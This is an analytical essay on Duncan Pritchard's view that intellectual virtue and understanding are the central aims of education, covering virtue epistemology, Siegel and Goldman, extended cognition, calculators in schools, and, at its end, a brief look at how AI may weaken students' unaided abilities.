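# Duncan Pritchard on Intellectual Virtue as the Central Aim of Education

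## Pritchard's question and the terms of his answer

The epistemology of education is the branch of philosophy concerned with what education should do for a student's knowledge, understanding and thinking. Education also has social, practical and political goals, such as helping children get along with each other, teaching them good handwriting and preparing them to be citizens. Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues that education's overarching goal for a student's mind should be good intellectual character, an integrated set of admirable traits such as curiosity, intellectual humility and intellectual tenacity. On this view, facts and skills still matter, as a starting point and because a person of good intellectual character will put them to good use.

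Pritchard took his doctorate at the University of St Andrews in 2000 and was a professor at the University of Edinburgh before he moved to Irvine. Much of his other work concerns luck, risk and radical scepticism. He also runs the Anteater Virtues, a programme that teaches intellectual virtues to Irvine's undergraduates. In Silva's *Interview Duncan H. Pritchard* (2025), he says the idea behind the programme is old and found its strongest expression in the 1800s with Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Henry Newman.

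Pritchard argues for intellectual virtue as the central aim of education in a series of papers. *Epistemic Virtue and the Epistemology of Education* (2013), published in the *Journal of Philosophy of Education*, argues that teaching may begin by promoting a pupil's cognitive success, which means getting things right, but should move on to promoting her cognitive agency, which is her own contribution to getting them right. It also ranks understanding above knowledge as the goal. *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education* (2014) asks whether schools that let children use calculators and computers now expect less of them. *Intellectual virtue, extended cognition, and the epistemology of education* (2015) appears in Jason Baehr's collection *Intellectual Virtues and Education*, which is usually dated 2016 but was published in December 2015.

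Pritchard distinguishes abilities from virtues in most detail in two papers, *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education* (2018), about imagined technology that would feel to its user like her own memory, and *Extended virtue epistemology* (2018). His handbook chapter *Cultivating Intellectual Virtues* (2022) defends the virtues against a rival ideal of critical thinking, and *Educating for Virtuous Intellectual Character and Valuing Truth* (2023) answers objections to building a love of truth into education. The latest statement of his view is "The AI Revolution in Education", a talk from the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division meeting of April 2026. According to the abstract in Temple University's *Pacific APA Virtual Symposium Watch Party*, AI differs from most earlier classroom technology because it can deprive students of the activities through which teachers cultivate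 intellectual character.

### Why education needs an epistemic goal

In the handbook chapter, Pritchard argues that the epistemic goal is essential to education. If an institution set out to indoctrinate its pupils with falsehoods and did nothing else for their minds, nobody would count that as education. The political goal also depends on the epistemic one, since a school cannot produce informed citizens without informing them.

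This establishes that education must do something for the mind, but not what that is. A crude answer is that it should fill students with facts. Pritchard calls this the "bucket" view and admits that educationalists do not hold it, though he thinks the popular media in Britain often do. A more careful version adds useful skills to the facts. He objects to both versions because rote learning might be the most efficient way to instil facts and routine skills, yet we think poorly of it. A security guard could supervise the drill as well as a teacher. Children who have learnt their arithmetical tables this way may not really understand the mathematics, so they are unlikely to be able to build on it without help.

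A defender of facts and skills could answer that the goal is fine and drill is just a bad method. I think this answer is incomplete, because she still has to say what drill leaves out, and the natural answer is the pupil's capacity to go on learning alone. But she could then widen her list to include skills that nobody acquires by drill, such as reasoning and weighing evidence. The objection from rote learning does not apply to that wider list. To argue that education should aim at something beyond even general reasoning skills, Pritchard needs a distinction between skills and virtues, which he bases on virtue epistemology.

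### Two forms of virtue epistemology

Virtue epistemology explains knowledge through the believer's abilities and character, whereas many other theories start from beliefs and ask what turns a true one into knowledge. Its two main forms differ over what an intellectual virtue is. For virtue reliabilists, the virtues include faculties such as perception and memory, which count as virtues because they reliably get things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* lists Alvin Goldman, John Greco and Ernest Sosa among the reliabilists. For virtue responsibilists, such as Lorraine Code and Linda Zagzebski, the virtues are refined character traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* adds inquisitiveness, fair-mindedness and thoroughness to the responsibilists' examples.

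A disagreement about reasons underlies this. Responsibilists tend to be epistemic internalists, who hold that a person who knows something must be able to find rational support for it on reflection. Reliabilists are externalists, who hold that a child who sees a bus coming knows that it is coming, even if she can't explain why her eyesight deserves trust.

Pritchard draws on both forms. He is close to the reliabilists about knowledge. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, he allows that a person can know things without having any intellectual virtue, so long as her success is creditable to her cognitive agency. (He thinks knowledge also requires a separate condition to exclude luck, which Sosa and Greco deny.) He sides with the responsibilists about education, because the traits he wants schools to cultivate are traits of character. These views are consistent, since what suffices for knowing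 something may fall well short of what a school should aim at, and his case depends on that gap. In James's *Anteater Virtues*, he tells a colleague that we come to know things about our surroundings just by opening our eyes in the morning, so knowledge can be a rather limited good.

In the 2014 paper, Pritchard uses "epistemic virtue" for both abilities and character traits. He thinks the choice matters little, because theorists who reserve the word for character traits still see abilities as a stage on the way to them, and theorists who apply it to both still think it good when an ability develops into a virtue of character. In the 2018 papers, he reserves "intellectual virtue" for character traits and calls everything else a mere cognitive ability. This distinction matters for extended cognition, the thesis that a device can become a proper part of a person's thinking. Pritchard defends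 the thesis in the 2014 paper, but because he uses one term for both kinds of trait, a reader could easily take his conclusion to cover curiosity and humility. In the 2018 papers, he denies that it does.

### What separates a virtue from an ability

The most important difference between an intellectual virtue and an ability is motivation. Having an intellectual virtue partly consists in valuing the truth and wanting it for its own sake, while an ability requires no such desire. In the neuromedia paper, Pritchard imagines a lawyer who believes that the defendant is innocent, does not care either way, and applies her mind only to building a compelling case for the prosecution. She reasons very well but shows no intellectual virtue in doing so. Pritchard concedes in a note that most real advocates are not like this, since a lawyer can care about the truth and still argue against her own opinion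 for the sake of a proper trial. He stipulates that the lawyer in his example lacks the love of truth, which is enough for his purpose of showing that a person can reason skilfully without it, but the example does not show how often this happens.

Reliabilists need not accept that the motive matters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual virtue* (2018) explains that for them any stable disposition that reliably produces true beliefs counts as an intellectual virtue, and it lists open-mindedness as an example alongside good vision and a knack for identifying birds. On this account, someone who stays open-minded purely for the sake of her reputation could have the virtue, whereas Pritchard would deny that she has it because he holds that nobody can manifest a virtue in a purely strategic way. The dispute is partly about the word "virtue", but it also presents schools with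 a real choice, since a school could aim at reliable habits of thought without caring why its students have them.

Philosophers also disagree about what the virtuous person loves. Pritchard defends veritism, roughly the view that truth is the one fundamental good of inquiry. *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, a reply to him, argues that a virtuous inquirer plausibly also values knowledge and justified belief for their own sake. If that is right, Pritchard's description of the virtuous motive is too narrow. The lawyer wouldn't fit the broader description either, so the contrast between virtues and abilities would still hold.

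Virtues are also acquired differently from abilities. We are born with some abilities, such as memory, and pick up others without noticing. A virtue takes practice and reflection, and people often develop one by emulating someone who has it. In *Extended virtue epistemology* Pritchard describes a parent who wants her child to become intellectually conscientious, so she questions the child whenever she jumps to conclusions and praises other people's care. The child might learn to behave exactly as a conscientious person would and still lack the virtue, because she must also endorse the trait herself and come to care about the truth. Inborn temperament can help, as natural boldness helps with intellectual courage, but it still has to be developed into a virtue. Virtues also have to be maintained, unlike an ability such as riding a bicycle, which people rarely forget. Someone who stops cultivating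 her humility can drift into a vice.

The texts differ on the role of reflection in exercising a virtue. *Extended virtue epistemology* describes reflection as involved in acquiring, sustaining and manifesting a virtue. In the later handbook chapter, Pritchard says that a virtue becomes second nature once mastered, so exercising it need not involve reflection. The later position seems more believable to me, since a curious person doesn't usually deliberate about being curious. But it is awkward for him, because his argument that no device can take over a virtue rests partly on the virtues being reflective.

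On the Aristotelian view, a virtue also lies between two vices, one of deficiency and one of excess. A person can be careless, or can be so conscientious that she obsesses over every trivial detail. Eyesight has no such excess, because sharper vision is always epistemically better and nobody's vision is too good to count as an ability. Pritchard calls this feature of the virtues arguable, and he sees a difficulty with his favourite example, Sherlock Holmes, who seems to have far too much of the virtue of being observant. He answers that excess would mean fussing over irrelevant details, whereas Holmes attends only to the details that matter.

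That answer preserves the Holmes example but weakens the contrast between virtues and abilities. It treats excess as bad judgement about what is relevant, and such judgement can affect the use of abilities too. Someone with a gift for mental arithmetic, for example, can waste her days on pointless sums. A subtler difference remains, because pointless sums do not make her worse at arithmetic, whereas on Pritchard's view a person with pointless scruples lacks the virtue of conscientiousness.

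Sherlock Holmes illustrates what it means to call the intellectual virtues active. When he and Watson look at the same room, Watson learns without effort that the window is open and that a revolver lies on the mantelpiece. Holmes examines the scene and works out that someone has faked it. A passive observer can gain knowledge through perception, but being observant means actively seeking the truth. Pritchard connects this with intellectual autonomy, the capacity to form one's own views and to decide which questions are worth asking.

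The claim about value is less secure. According to Pritchard, intellectual virtues are plausible candidates for final value, value that does not depend on usefulness, because a flourishing life partly consists in having them. Abilities are at most necessary conditions for such a life. A virtuous person might let a skill go once it stopped being useful and became burdensome to maintain, but she would never willingly lose a virtue. Pritchard's test in the handbook chapter is whether one would still prefer to have the virtues if they brought no practical advantage, and he holds that one would. I am not sure how much the test shows, since plenty of people would say the same about their memory or their eyesight. The 2014 paper also reports that virtue epistemologists consider epistemic virtues in the broad sense, including abilities, valuable for their own sake as manifestations of cognitive agency.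 It adds only that their place in a flourishing life is "particularly true" of the intellectual virtues. By 2018, Pritchard had turned this difference of degree into something like a difference in kind.

Finally, virtues are broad and abilities tend to be narrow. The ability to do simple sums in one's head is useful for simple sums, while conscientiousness is useful in almost any inquiry. This breadth is connected to what Pritchard calls the virtues' managerial role, in which they direct the abilities and not the other way round. A conscientious scientist who wants to get things right sees that she should check her data again, and she uses her eyesight, memory and statistical training to do it. Newman similarly wrote that education should give the mind "power over its own faculties", in a passage that Pakaluk quotes in *Intellectual Virtues, What?*.

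Whether people have traits this broad is partly an empirical question. Situationists cite work in social psychology to argue that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does. In the handbook chapter, Pritchard calls their critique highly contentious but concedes that, if correct, it would be devastating for his educational proposal. He had addressed it earlier with J. Adam Carter. According to the abstract of their paper, which appears in Palermos's *Epistemic Situationism, Epistemic Dependence and the Epistemology of Education* (2014), the challenge looks strong at first but fails against virtue epistemology correctly understood.

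Aristotle would have had a different objection to the list because, as Pritchard acknowledges to James, he would not have been happy to separate the intellectual virtues from the moral ones. Pritchard separates them by motive. The intellectual virtues are motivated by a desire for truth, and the moral ones by something like compassion. But in a note to the neuromedia paper, Pritchard accepts that, on most conceptions of virtue, a teacher cannot develop the intellectual virtues without also developing the moral and practical ones. If so, educating for intellectual character would shape students well beyond the epistemic goal he started from.

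All these contrasts compare the intellectual virtues with eyesight, memory or arithmetic. Critical thinking is much more like the virtues. The philosopher of education Harvey Siegel has long defended it as the proper aim of schooling, and in the handbook chapter Pritchard grants that its skills are also general, active and managerial. These three features therefore distinguish curiosity from good eyesight but not from critical thinking. The main remaining difference is the motive, love of truth, along with the related point that virtues are part of a person's fundamental values and so part of who she is. Pritchard adds that a critical thinker who did love the truth would probably end up with the virtues anyway. The lawyer therefore reappears in this chapter as an expert critical thinker who wants only to win her cases. Anyone who thinks her education was complete has little reason to prefer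 Pritchard's goal to Siegel's.

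## Why understanding, and not true belief or knowledge, is the goal

Pritchard and Siegel disagree about which intellectual traits a school should cultivate. In the 2013 paper, Pritchard deals with a prior question, namely how much a pupil's own thinking should contribute to what she gets right, and concludes that education should ultimately aim at understanding. The paper's abstract gives the argument in outline, and the reasons for its steps can be rebuilt from his other papers:

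1. A school may begin by promoting cognitive success, because children need some true beliefs and basic skills to start from.
2. A pupil can have many true beliefs, and even a lot of knowledge, while contributing little to getting them. She can pick them up through drill or take someone's word for them.
3. She will eventually have to learn without a teacher, so the school should go on to develop her cognitive agency.
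4. Cognitive agency lies on a continuum. At its upper end are cognitive achievements, successes that she owes mainly to her own abilities.
5. Knowledge does not require a cognitive achievement, but understanding does.
6. Understanding, and not knowledge, is therefore the epistemic goal of education.

In *Education*, a textbook chapter, Pritchard goes through the same stages. He considers knowledge a more sophisticated goal than true belief but still finds it lacking, since pupils can passively acquire plenty of knowledge by rote too. In the handbook chapter, he uses chemistry as an example and accepts that nobody can learn it without knowing key facts about the periodic table. But a pupil who can only cite her teacher or textbook for those facts doesn't understand them, because she can't explain why they are true or defend them. He thinks this matters even more in history, where many facts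 are open to dispute.

### Knowledge without achievement, and achievement without knowledge

The claim that knowledge does not require an achievement is controversial. Greco, Sosa and other "robust" virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge simply is a cognitive achievement. Their view neatly explains why knowledge seems better than a lucky guess. We value success through ability more than success through luck in any activity, and on their view knowledge is success through ability in thinking. If they are right, a school that aims at knowledge already aims at achievement, and Pritchard loses his reason for making understanding the goal instead.

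He replies that knowledge and achievement can each occur without the other. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, trace the claim that knowledge can occur without achievement to Jennifer Lackey's work on testimony. Suppose a newcomer to a city asks a passer-by for directions, and the passer-by tells her the right way. She now knows the way, but mainly because the passer-by knew it. She contributed something, since she presumably wouldn't have asked a toddler or believed an absurd answer. For Pritchard, that is enough for knowledge, which requires only that her success be significantly attributable to her cognitive agency, but not for an achievement, which requires that it be primarily attributable to her.

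The other half concerns a man who drives through the countryside, looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is one. Unknown to him, he happened to look at the only real barn in an area full of façades. His eyesight worked perfectly, so Pritchard credits him with an achievement. But Pritchard thinks the man doesn't know that it is a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong. Pritchard compares him to an archer who picks a target at random and skilfully hits the centre, not realising that force fields protect every other target on the range. The hit still seems to be the archer's achievement, and the driver's success has the same structure.

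The directions case matters more for education than the barn case, because many pupils know things on someone else's authority. A reader who thinks the driver does know that he saw a barn can reject the barn case and still accept the argument. A robust virtue epistemologist could object that the newcomer deserves credit for choosing a sensible person to ask. But if that is an achievement, it is a very modest one, and Pritchard could reply that schools should aim at something more demanding.

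### The house fire

Suppose a house near a school burns down because of faulty wiring, and three pupils discuss the cause. The first guesses that it was the wiring, so she has only a true belief. The second learnt the cause from a fire officer. He knows it was the wiring, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down. Pritchard uses a similar case of a young child to show that knowledge doesn't always involve understanding or achievement. The third has learnt that a loose connection can heat up when current flows through it and ignite the material around it. When she hears the officer's explanation, she can work out whether the fire would have started with the power off. All three pupils would get full marks on a test that asked only for the cause of the fire.

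The third pupil meets the conditions for understanding that Pritchard sets out in the neuromedia paper. She grasps why the explanation is true and how its parts are related, and she can do more than repeat it. This is why Pritchard calls understanding an active state, whereas someone can come to know something just by being told it.

He also thinks that a person can understand without knowing. Carter and Gordon report his example of a man who asks what burned his house down and happens to pick the one real fire officer in a group of people in fancy dress. Any of the others would have given him a false answer. Pritchard holds that the man does not know the cause, because he could easily have asked an impostor, but that he may well understand why the house burned down. In *Knowledge and understanding*, Pritchard uses cases of both kinds to reject a standard view in the philosophy of science,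 that understanding is knowledge of causes.

This result is awkward for a theory of education. A pupil who stumbled on the one accurate website among a hundred hoaxes could, on Pritchard's view, understand her topic, but her teacher should still worry about how she chose the site. A school that aims at understanding must therefore still care whether its pupils know things.

### Which understanding is valuable?

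Pritchard does not consider every achievement valuable for its own sake. Someone who looks out of the window at night and sees that it is dark has got something right through her own ability, but this is hardly worth prizing. He therefore distinguishes two grades of cognitive achievement:

- **Weak:** a success that is because of one's cognitive ability.
- **Strong:** a success of this kind that also involves overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising a significant level of ability.

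Pritchard attributes final value only to strong achievements. He argues that understanding is one because people often have to work to piece an explanation together, and those who see it at once are often experts. This would explain why understanding is distinctively valuable and knowledge is not, as he argued in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* (2008).

Carter and Gordon object that understanding is sometimes easy. They imagine Lauren, who works out why M-theory, a theory in physics, requires eleven dimensions, and also why a tumble dryer has stopped. The physics takes serious intellectual ability, but the dryer is just unplugged, so Lauren understands why it stopped without overcoming a significant obstacle or showing much skill. They also describe Forrest, a novice fire officer who isn't particularly bright. He notices faulty wiring at a burnt-out house and recognises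 it as the cause from what he learned in the first days of his training. He understands why the house burned down but can say very little more, whereas a scientist who had analysed the site could say a great deal. Carter and Gordon argue that if Pritchard denied that Lauren and Forrest really understand, he would also have to deny much of the understanding that we ordinarily credit to people.

They attribute the special value to what they call rich objectual understanding, the understanding of a broad subject such as electromagnetism or a period of history. A person who has it grasps a large network of connected claims, can say how a change in one would affect the others, and can easily fit in new information. They argue that when understanding why a particular thing happened seems especially valuable, the person also has this richer understanding of the subject.

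The objection is a problem for the 2013 argument because the abstract has no step between cognitive achievement and understanding. Lauren's dryer is a case of understanding without a strong achievement. Carter and Gordon also suspect that some strong achievements are cases of knowledge without understanding. For example, a historian might spend years establishing the date of a letter without coming to understand anything new.

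Pritchard can keep his conclusion about education if he makes the goal more specific. Pupils could collect many easy explanations without getting far in a subject, so the goal should be a rich understanding of the subject. His own examples fit this goal, since the history student he admires has a "rich and nuanced appreciation" of history as a whole. In the later *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Pritchard gives objectual understanding a core role in inquiry.

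### From understanding to virtue

A student can have a rich understanding of a subject without loving the truth. Imagine one who wants to be a surgeon for the salary and studies biology only because medical schools require it. She could still understand biology thoroughly, explain it to her classmates and solve new problems. Pritchard's account of understanding does not exclude her, because it concerns what she grasps and what she can do with it, not why she wanted to grasp it.

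In the neuromedia paper, Pritchard says that the two goals fit together because developing intellectual character naturally produces people who seek to understand. This is a reason to think that virtue leads to understanding, but the example of the would-be surgeon shows that understanding does not require virtue. Her ability to think well would have counted as an epistemic virtue by the broad standard of Pritchard's 2014 paper, but it does not by the narrower standard of his 2018 papers, so he needs a further premise.

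Pritchard could argue that people who love the truth keep seeking understanding even when nobody rewards them for it. The surgeon has little reason to understand anything that won't advance her career, and once she qualifies, there may be few exams to motivate her. If the premise is true, a school that wants its pupils to seek understanding throughout their lives has a reason to cultivate the love of truth. But this is an empirical claim, and people also learn a great deal for practical reasons, such as to understand a sick relative's diagnosis. It would help him less to say that the virtues are valuable in themselves as parts of a flourishing life, because that would justify teaching them whether or not they had anything to do with understanding, and the 2013 argument would no longer be needed.

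### Siegel's alternative

Siegel wants students to respond to evidence, evaluate reasons and defend their views, but he would not make the love of truth part of the goal. His main argument is that, out of respect for students, teachers should give them a significant say in which virtues they come to value. He therefore thinks teachers should foster critical thinking while also inviting students to judge for themselves whether it is worthwhile. As Pritchard explains in the handbook chapter, a student taught this way could apply her critical skills to critical thinking itself and come to doubt its ultimate value.

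In the 2023 paper, Pritchard replies that education for virtue concerns how students think and doesn't tell them what to think. He says it commits them to only one value, truth, which any teacher has to care about. He adds that Siegel isn't neutral either, since Siegel too values some intellectual traits over others and treats students' autonomy as paramount. In the handbook chapter, Pritchard argues that autonomy depends on caring about truth, because nobody can competently make up her own mind without wanting to know the relevant facts.

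These replies show that Siegel needs students to care about truth, but not that he needs them to care about it for its own sake. To establish that, Pritchard imagines an education that presents truth as valuable only for practical purposes such as better grades. Such an education would give a pupil no reason to object to parroting answers she didn't understand, as long as she passed the exam. That sounds like a bad education, but Siegel isn't proposing it. His teachers could leave open whether truth is valuable for its own sake and let students argue about it, and the surgeon might do very well at such a school.

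### Goldman and the value of truth

Alvin Goldman proposes a simpler aim. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he evaluates social institutions, including schools, by whether they produce true beliefs in the people who use them. This view is attractive because people need true beliefs to catch the right train or take the right dose of a medicine, and they usually have to rely on others for those beliefs. Goldman can also explain why understanding and critical thinking matter, since both help people reach further truths.

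*Social epistemology and the aim(s) of education* weighs Goldman's aim against Siegel's. It argues that some of Siegel's objections challenge whether true belief is a sufficient aim, but that he fails to recognise truth as a necessary one. It proposes knowledge in a "strong" sense as the aim. How far this differs from Pritchard's goal of understanding depends on how strong the knowledge has to be. If pupils had to be able to justify everything they knew, they would be close to understanding it.

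Pritchard agrees with Goldman that truth is the fundamental epistemic good, but he disagrees about what it means to value truth. In *In Defence of Veritism* (2021), he takes Goldman to hold that inquirers should maximise the number of their true beliefs, which he finds implausible. He imagines two doors, one hiding a deep truth about the universe and the other hiding the twelfth item on a café menu. A maximiser should be indifferent between them, since each offers one truth, but someone who cares about truth would choose the first. A maximiser would also do better to memorise menus than to attempt serious science, which is difficult and may fail. In *Veritic Desire* (2021), Pritchard argues that it is hopeless even to try to count one's beliefs. Sitting outside a coffee shop, he can't say whether he has one belief about its sign or separate beliefs about its colour, shape and distance.

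A defender of Goldman could answer that only important truths count. Pritchard rejects this because a deep truth may have no practical use, and he thinks an intellectually virtuous person would prefer it anyway, out of love for the truth. This is a reasonable point about the virtuous person's motives, but a less persuasive objection to Goldman's aim for schools, because education also has practical and political goals, and a school can choose which truths to teach partly for their usefulness.

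Pritchard compares the virtuous inquirer to a mapmaker. A map must show the main features of the terrain to be useful, and minor details are neither necessary nor sufficient. He also uses the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a television set without knowing it. Most of the hero's everyday beliefs are true, including those about what he is doing today and what the capital of France is. But his friends and his wife are actors, so he is fundamentally wrong about his life. For Pritchard, then, to love the truth is to want to understand the fundamental nature of reality, including social reality and oneself.

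The 2023 paper applies this idea to education. A student who values truth in this way deepens her understanding of a subject as she moves from one question to the next. In *Understanding and veritism* (2024), Pritchard adds that someone who gets the right answer from an expert but can't make sense of it should keep inquiring, and that a person who cares about truth would want to.

### Does the later view change the 2013 argument?

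Pritchard still thinks understanding is the goal, but his reason has changed. In 2013, he based his case for understanding on cognitive achievement. In *Veritic Desire*, he says that the value of achievement is broadly ethical, not epistemic. Most people who want to stand on top of Everest would rather climb it than be dropped there by helicopter, and a virtuous person would likewise rather reach the truth through her own skill. But this preference is not part of her love of truth, and she may sensibly take an easier route when one is available. Pritchard now holds that understanding matters epistemically because it gives her a better grasp of the truth, whether or not it is an achievement.

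Pritchard's view changed gradually. In *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, he urged readers to look beyond Goldman's veritism to the special value of certain epistemic standings, but by 2014 he had published "Truth as the Fundamental Epistemic Good". Some philosophers reject the later view. Greco argues that things can be related to truth in ways other than as a means to it, and that these other relations may give rise to further fundamental epistemic goods. Ryan, in *Мудрость, а не веритизм* ("Wisdom, not veritism"), holds that the virtuous person ultimately loves wisdom. A school could accept either view and still aim at understanding.

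The later argument avoids Carter and Gordon's objection because it doesn't require understanding to be a strong achievement. But it makes rote learning harder to criticise. In *Veritic Desire*, Pritchard says that understanding consists in possessing a body of interrelated truths, including truths about how they are related. He adds that someone who knows a truth without understanding it has merely failed to grasp some further truths. A pupil could memorise those further truths from a textbook along with the rest. Pritchard would presumably answer that memorising a truth is not the same as grasping it. But he rejects the philosopher Stephen Grimm's proposal that grasping involves a distinctive kind of knowledge beyond a body of truths, so he still has to explain what a pupil who has memorised the whole textbook lacks.

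## Technology in schooling: what can be handed to a device and what cannot

A pupil with a phone has little need to memorise a textbook, because she can look up almost anything in it within seconds. In 2014, Pritchard argued that relying on such devices need not make her education worse. In 2018, he added that a device can take over her cognitive abilities but not her intellectual virtues. He now applies this point to AI, which he thinks will weaken students' intellectual virtues unless they keep up the activities that develop them.

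### The test for extended cognition

People off-load a good deal of thinking to devices, for example by using a GPS to navigate. Usually the device is just an instrument, but according to the thesis of extended cognition, it can sometimes become part of the person's own thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this idea in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Schwengerer explains in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind* that Clark and Chalmers think the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. Under their "parity principle," if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

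Not every notebook passes this test. Otto almost always has his with him, consults it easily and trusts it more or less automatically. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard adds that the process must be integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. For instance, something a woman sees can prompt a memory, which can change where she looks next. If her eyes and her memory conflict, she may discount one or look again. A device that interacted with her other abilities in this way could give her knowledge, even if she had no independent reason to trust it.

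Pritchard doesn't find Otto very convincing, because consulting a notebook still feels like using a tool. Other philosophers reject the thesis altogether and hold that devices only support thinking in the brain or body. Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, notes that the two views make the same predictions, so experiments cannot decide between them. That is a problem for any educational policy that depends on whether a pupil's device is part of her mind.

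### The pupil with the calculator

Pritchard's 2014 paper starts from a common complaint among older people in Britain that they had to do hard sums in their heads at school, while children now use calculators. He replies that schools had a practical reason for teaching mental arithmetic. Before 1971, a pound was 20 shillings and a shilling was 12 pence, and shoppers could not easily work out their bills on paper. Mass-produced pocket calculators did not reach Britain until the early 1970s. Decimal coins and electronic tills have since made the skill much less useful.

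Pritchard argues that pupils need not have lost anything when schools changed. He distinguishes two kinds of scaffolding, the temporary support that a teacher gives a learner. In "non-extended" scaffolding, a teacher works through sums on a whiteboard until the pupil can do them on paper and eventually in her head, so that she no longer needs the whiteboard. In "extended" scaffolding, the teacher explains basic arithmetic in the same way but then shows the pupil how to use a calculator for harder sums. The pupil keeps the calculator, since she can expect to have one in ordinary life. The scaffolding is the way the teacher introduces the calculator, not the calculator itself. Pritchard compares this to building a bridge over a gorge, where the builders remove the scaffolding but leave the two sides connected.

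Depending on a calculator leaves a pupil with weaker cognitive powers if only processes inside her body count as her own, but the calculator may have enhanced those powers if it is part of her thinking. Pritchard argues that virtue epistemology allows it to be part of her thinking, because the theory credits her success to her cognitive agency, which need not be confined to her body. He concludes that people who complain of "dumbing down" have assumed, without argument, that only unaided thinking counts.

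They could reply that the pupil has really gained an unaided skill, that of operating a calculator. Pritchard anticipates this reply and answers that it puts virtue epistemology at odds with a productive research programme in cognitive science. That is a reason to avoid the reply, but it hardly refutes it. The dispute may not matter much in the classroom, since he accepts that someone who cares only about unaided abilities could still favour teaching with calculators, partly for practical reasons.

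His example is also appealing largely because the pupil's first lessons taught her what multiplication is, which gives her some chance of noticing an absurd answer. Another pupil might press the keys just as smoothly without any idea of what they do. Her calculator could be equally well integrated, but we could fairly say that her school had expected too little of her. The first pupil's understanding of arithmetic seems to be what makes her education acceptable, whether or not the calculator is part of her mind.

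According to Cassinadri, Pritchard concedes in his 2015 chapter that genuine extension may be rare in schools, in which case his proposal would be of little help. Cassinadri adds that a device that extends one ability may still weaken another ability or a virtue, so he wants teachers to weigh these "cognitive trade-offs" case by case. A teacher might ban calculators while young children learn simple sums and allow them later, when losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters less.

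If a school aims only at unaided abilities, pupils should ideally sit exams without devices. Pritchard argues in the 2014 paper that if the school aims at extended abilities instead, an exam that allows the device could be the best test. Cassinadri gives the example of a physics student who sensibly prefers a calculator to mental arithmetic for a complex computation. But he also cites two studies in which some pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft flew poorly by hand. Schools have a similar reason to examine some skills without devices, since devices can fail. An exam that allows devices must also leave some of the work to the student, because otherwise it would test only the device.

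### The limit drawn in 2018

In the neuromedia paper, Pritchard asks what teachers would have left to do if technology could take over most of a pupil's abilities. With neuromedia, a girl who wondered how many moons Saturn has would have the answer come to mind as though she had remembered it. She might also speak a foreign language without having studied it. Pritchard considers this a much clearer case of extended cognition than Otto's notebook. Schools could stop teaching many facts and skills, but he thinks they would still have to develop intellectual character.

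Pritchard illustrates the point with Watson's eyesight and Holmes's virtue of being observant. An implant might let Watson magnify distant details, and if he came to use it without noticing it, his eyesight would then be extended. The same implant would sharpen Holmes's eyesight, but Holmes would still have to decide what was worth examining and want to know the truth about the crime.

*Extended virtue epistemology* describes a harder case, in which a woman carries a device that prompts her to reconsider her reasons whenever she makes a judgement too automatically. Eventually, she uses it as smoothly as another person might catch herself rushing to a conclusion. Pritchard accepts that she now has an extended ability, but it may be only a habit, since she may not care about the truth or have endorsed the habit herself. If she comes to do both, and keeps the device because she believes it helps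 her get things right, Pritchard says that she has the virtue but that the device has become an instrument she chooses to use.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A device is part of a person's thinking only if it works on a par with an inner process, which often means that she uses it without reflection.
2. A trait is an intellectual virtue only if she endorses it on reflection and it involves a love of truth.
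3. If she uses a device because she has concluded on reflection that it helps her reach the truth, she is using it as an instrument.
4. Therefore, no device can be part of an intellectual virtue.

The second step follows from Pritchard's definition of a virtue. A reliabilist could say that the woman had an extended virtue before she endorsed her habit. But the conclusion also needs the third step, which is doubtful. A scientist may have excellent reasons to trust her eyesight and deliberately use it to check her data, but that doesn't turn her eyesight into an instrument. It is unclear why a well-integrated device should be different. Pritchard also says that the virtues guide a person's abilities, "extended or otherwise". If such guidance always turned a device into an instrument, virtuous people could have no extended abilities for their virtues to guide.

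His later view that virtues become second nature makes the third step harder to defend. The woman might endorse her device once and then, after years of practice, use it without thinking about it, while still caring about the truth. The 2015 chapter complicates matters further. Pritchard holds there that a student integrates a device into her thinking only if she uses it with due diligence, which requires virtues such as conscientiousness (quoted in Turner 2022, *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*). By 2018, he thought integration needed no reflection at all and that reflective use could prevent it.

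In the neuromedia paper, Pritchard says it is "built into these traits" that they belong to a person's unextended character, which suggests that he relies heavily on how the traits are defined. He is more cautious in *Extended cognition and humility*, where he sees no barrier in principle to extended processes helping someone develop and show humility, although he thinks there may be limits.

It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a device can remind a pupil to check her sources, but she does not have the virtue unless she cares whether they are right. This matters to a school that already wants its pupils to love the truth. It gives Siegel, who would let students decide whether to love the truth, no new reason to agree that schools should have this aim.

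Schwengerer offers some support for the third step in the case of the internet. He imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory who looks up historical events on his phone and repeats whatever the first websites say. Gotto meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions because he always has the phone with him and trusts it automatically. But a virtuous user would compare several sources, knowing that companies can manipulate search rankings. Schwengerer concludes that, on Clark and Chalmers's account, the internet cannot be part of a virtuous person's mind. The conflict between automatic trust and intellectual virtue is much weaker for a calculator, which rarely needs checking. He proposes treating integration as a matter of degree, so that a device can be partly integrated while its user remains critical. That would also make Pritchard's distinction between extended abilities and instruments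 less sharp.

### How AI could weaken a virtue it cannot replace

In the abstract of a talk of 11 April 2026, *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, Pritchard predicts that AI will become part of students' thinking, as natural to use as their own memory or reasoning. Because AI often produces better results, he expects students to have less reason to develop these unaided abilities, which he warns may then degrade.

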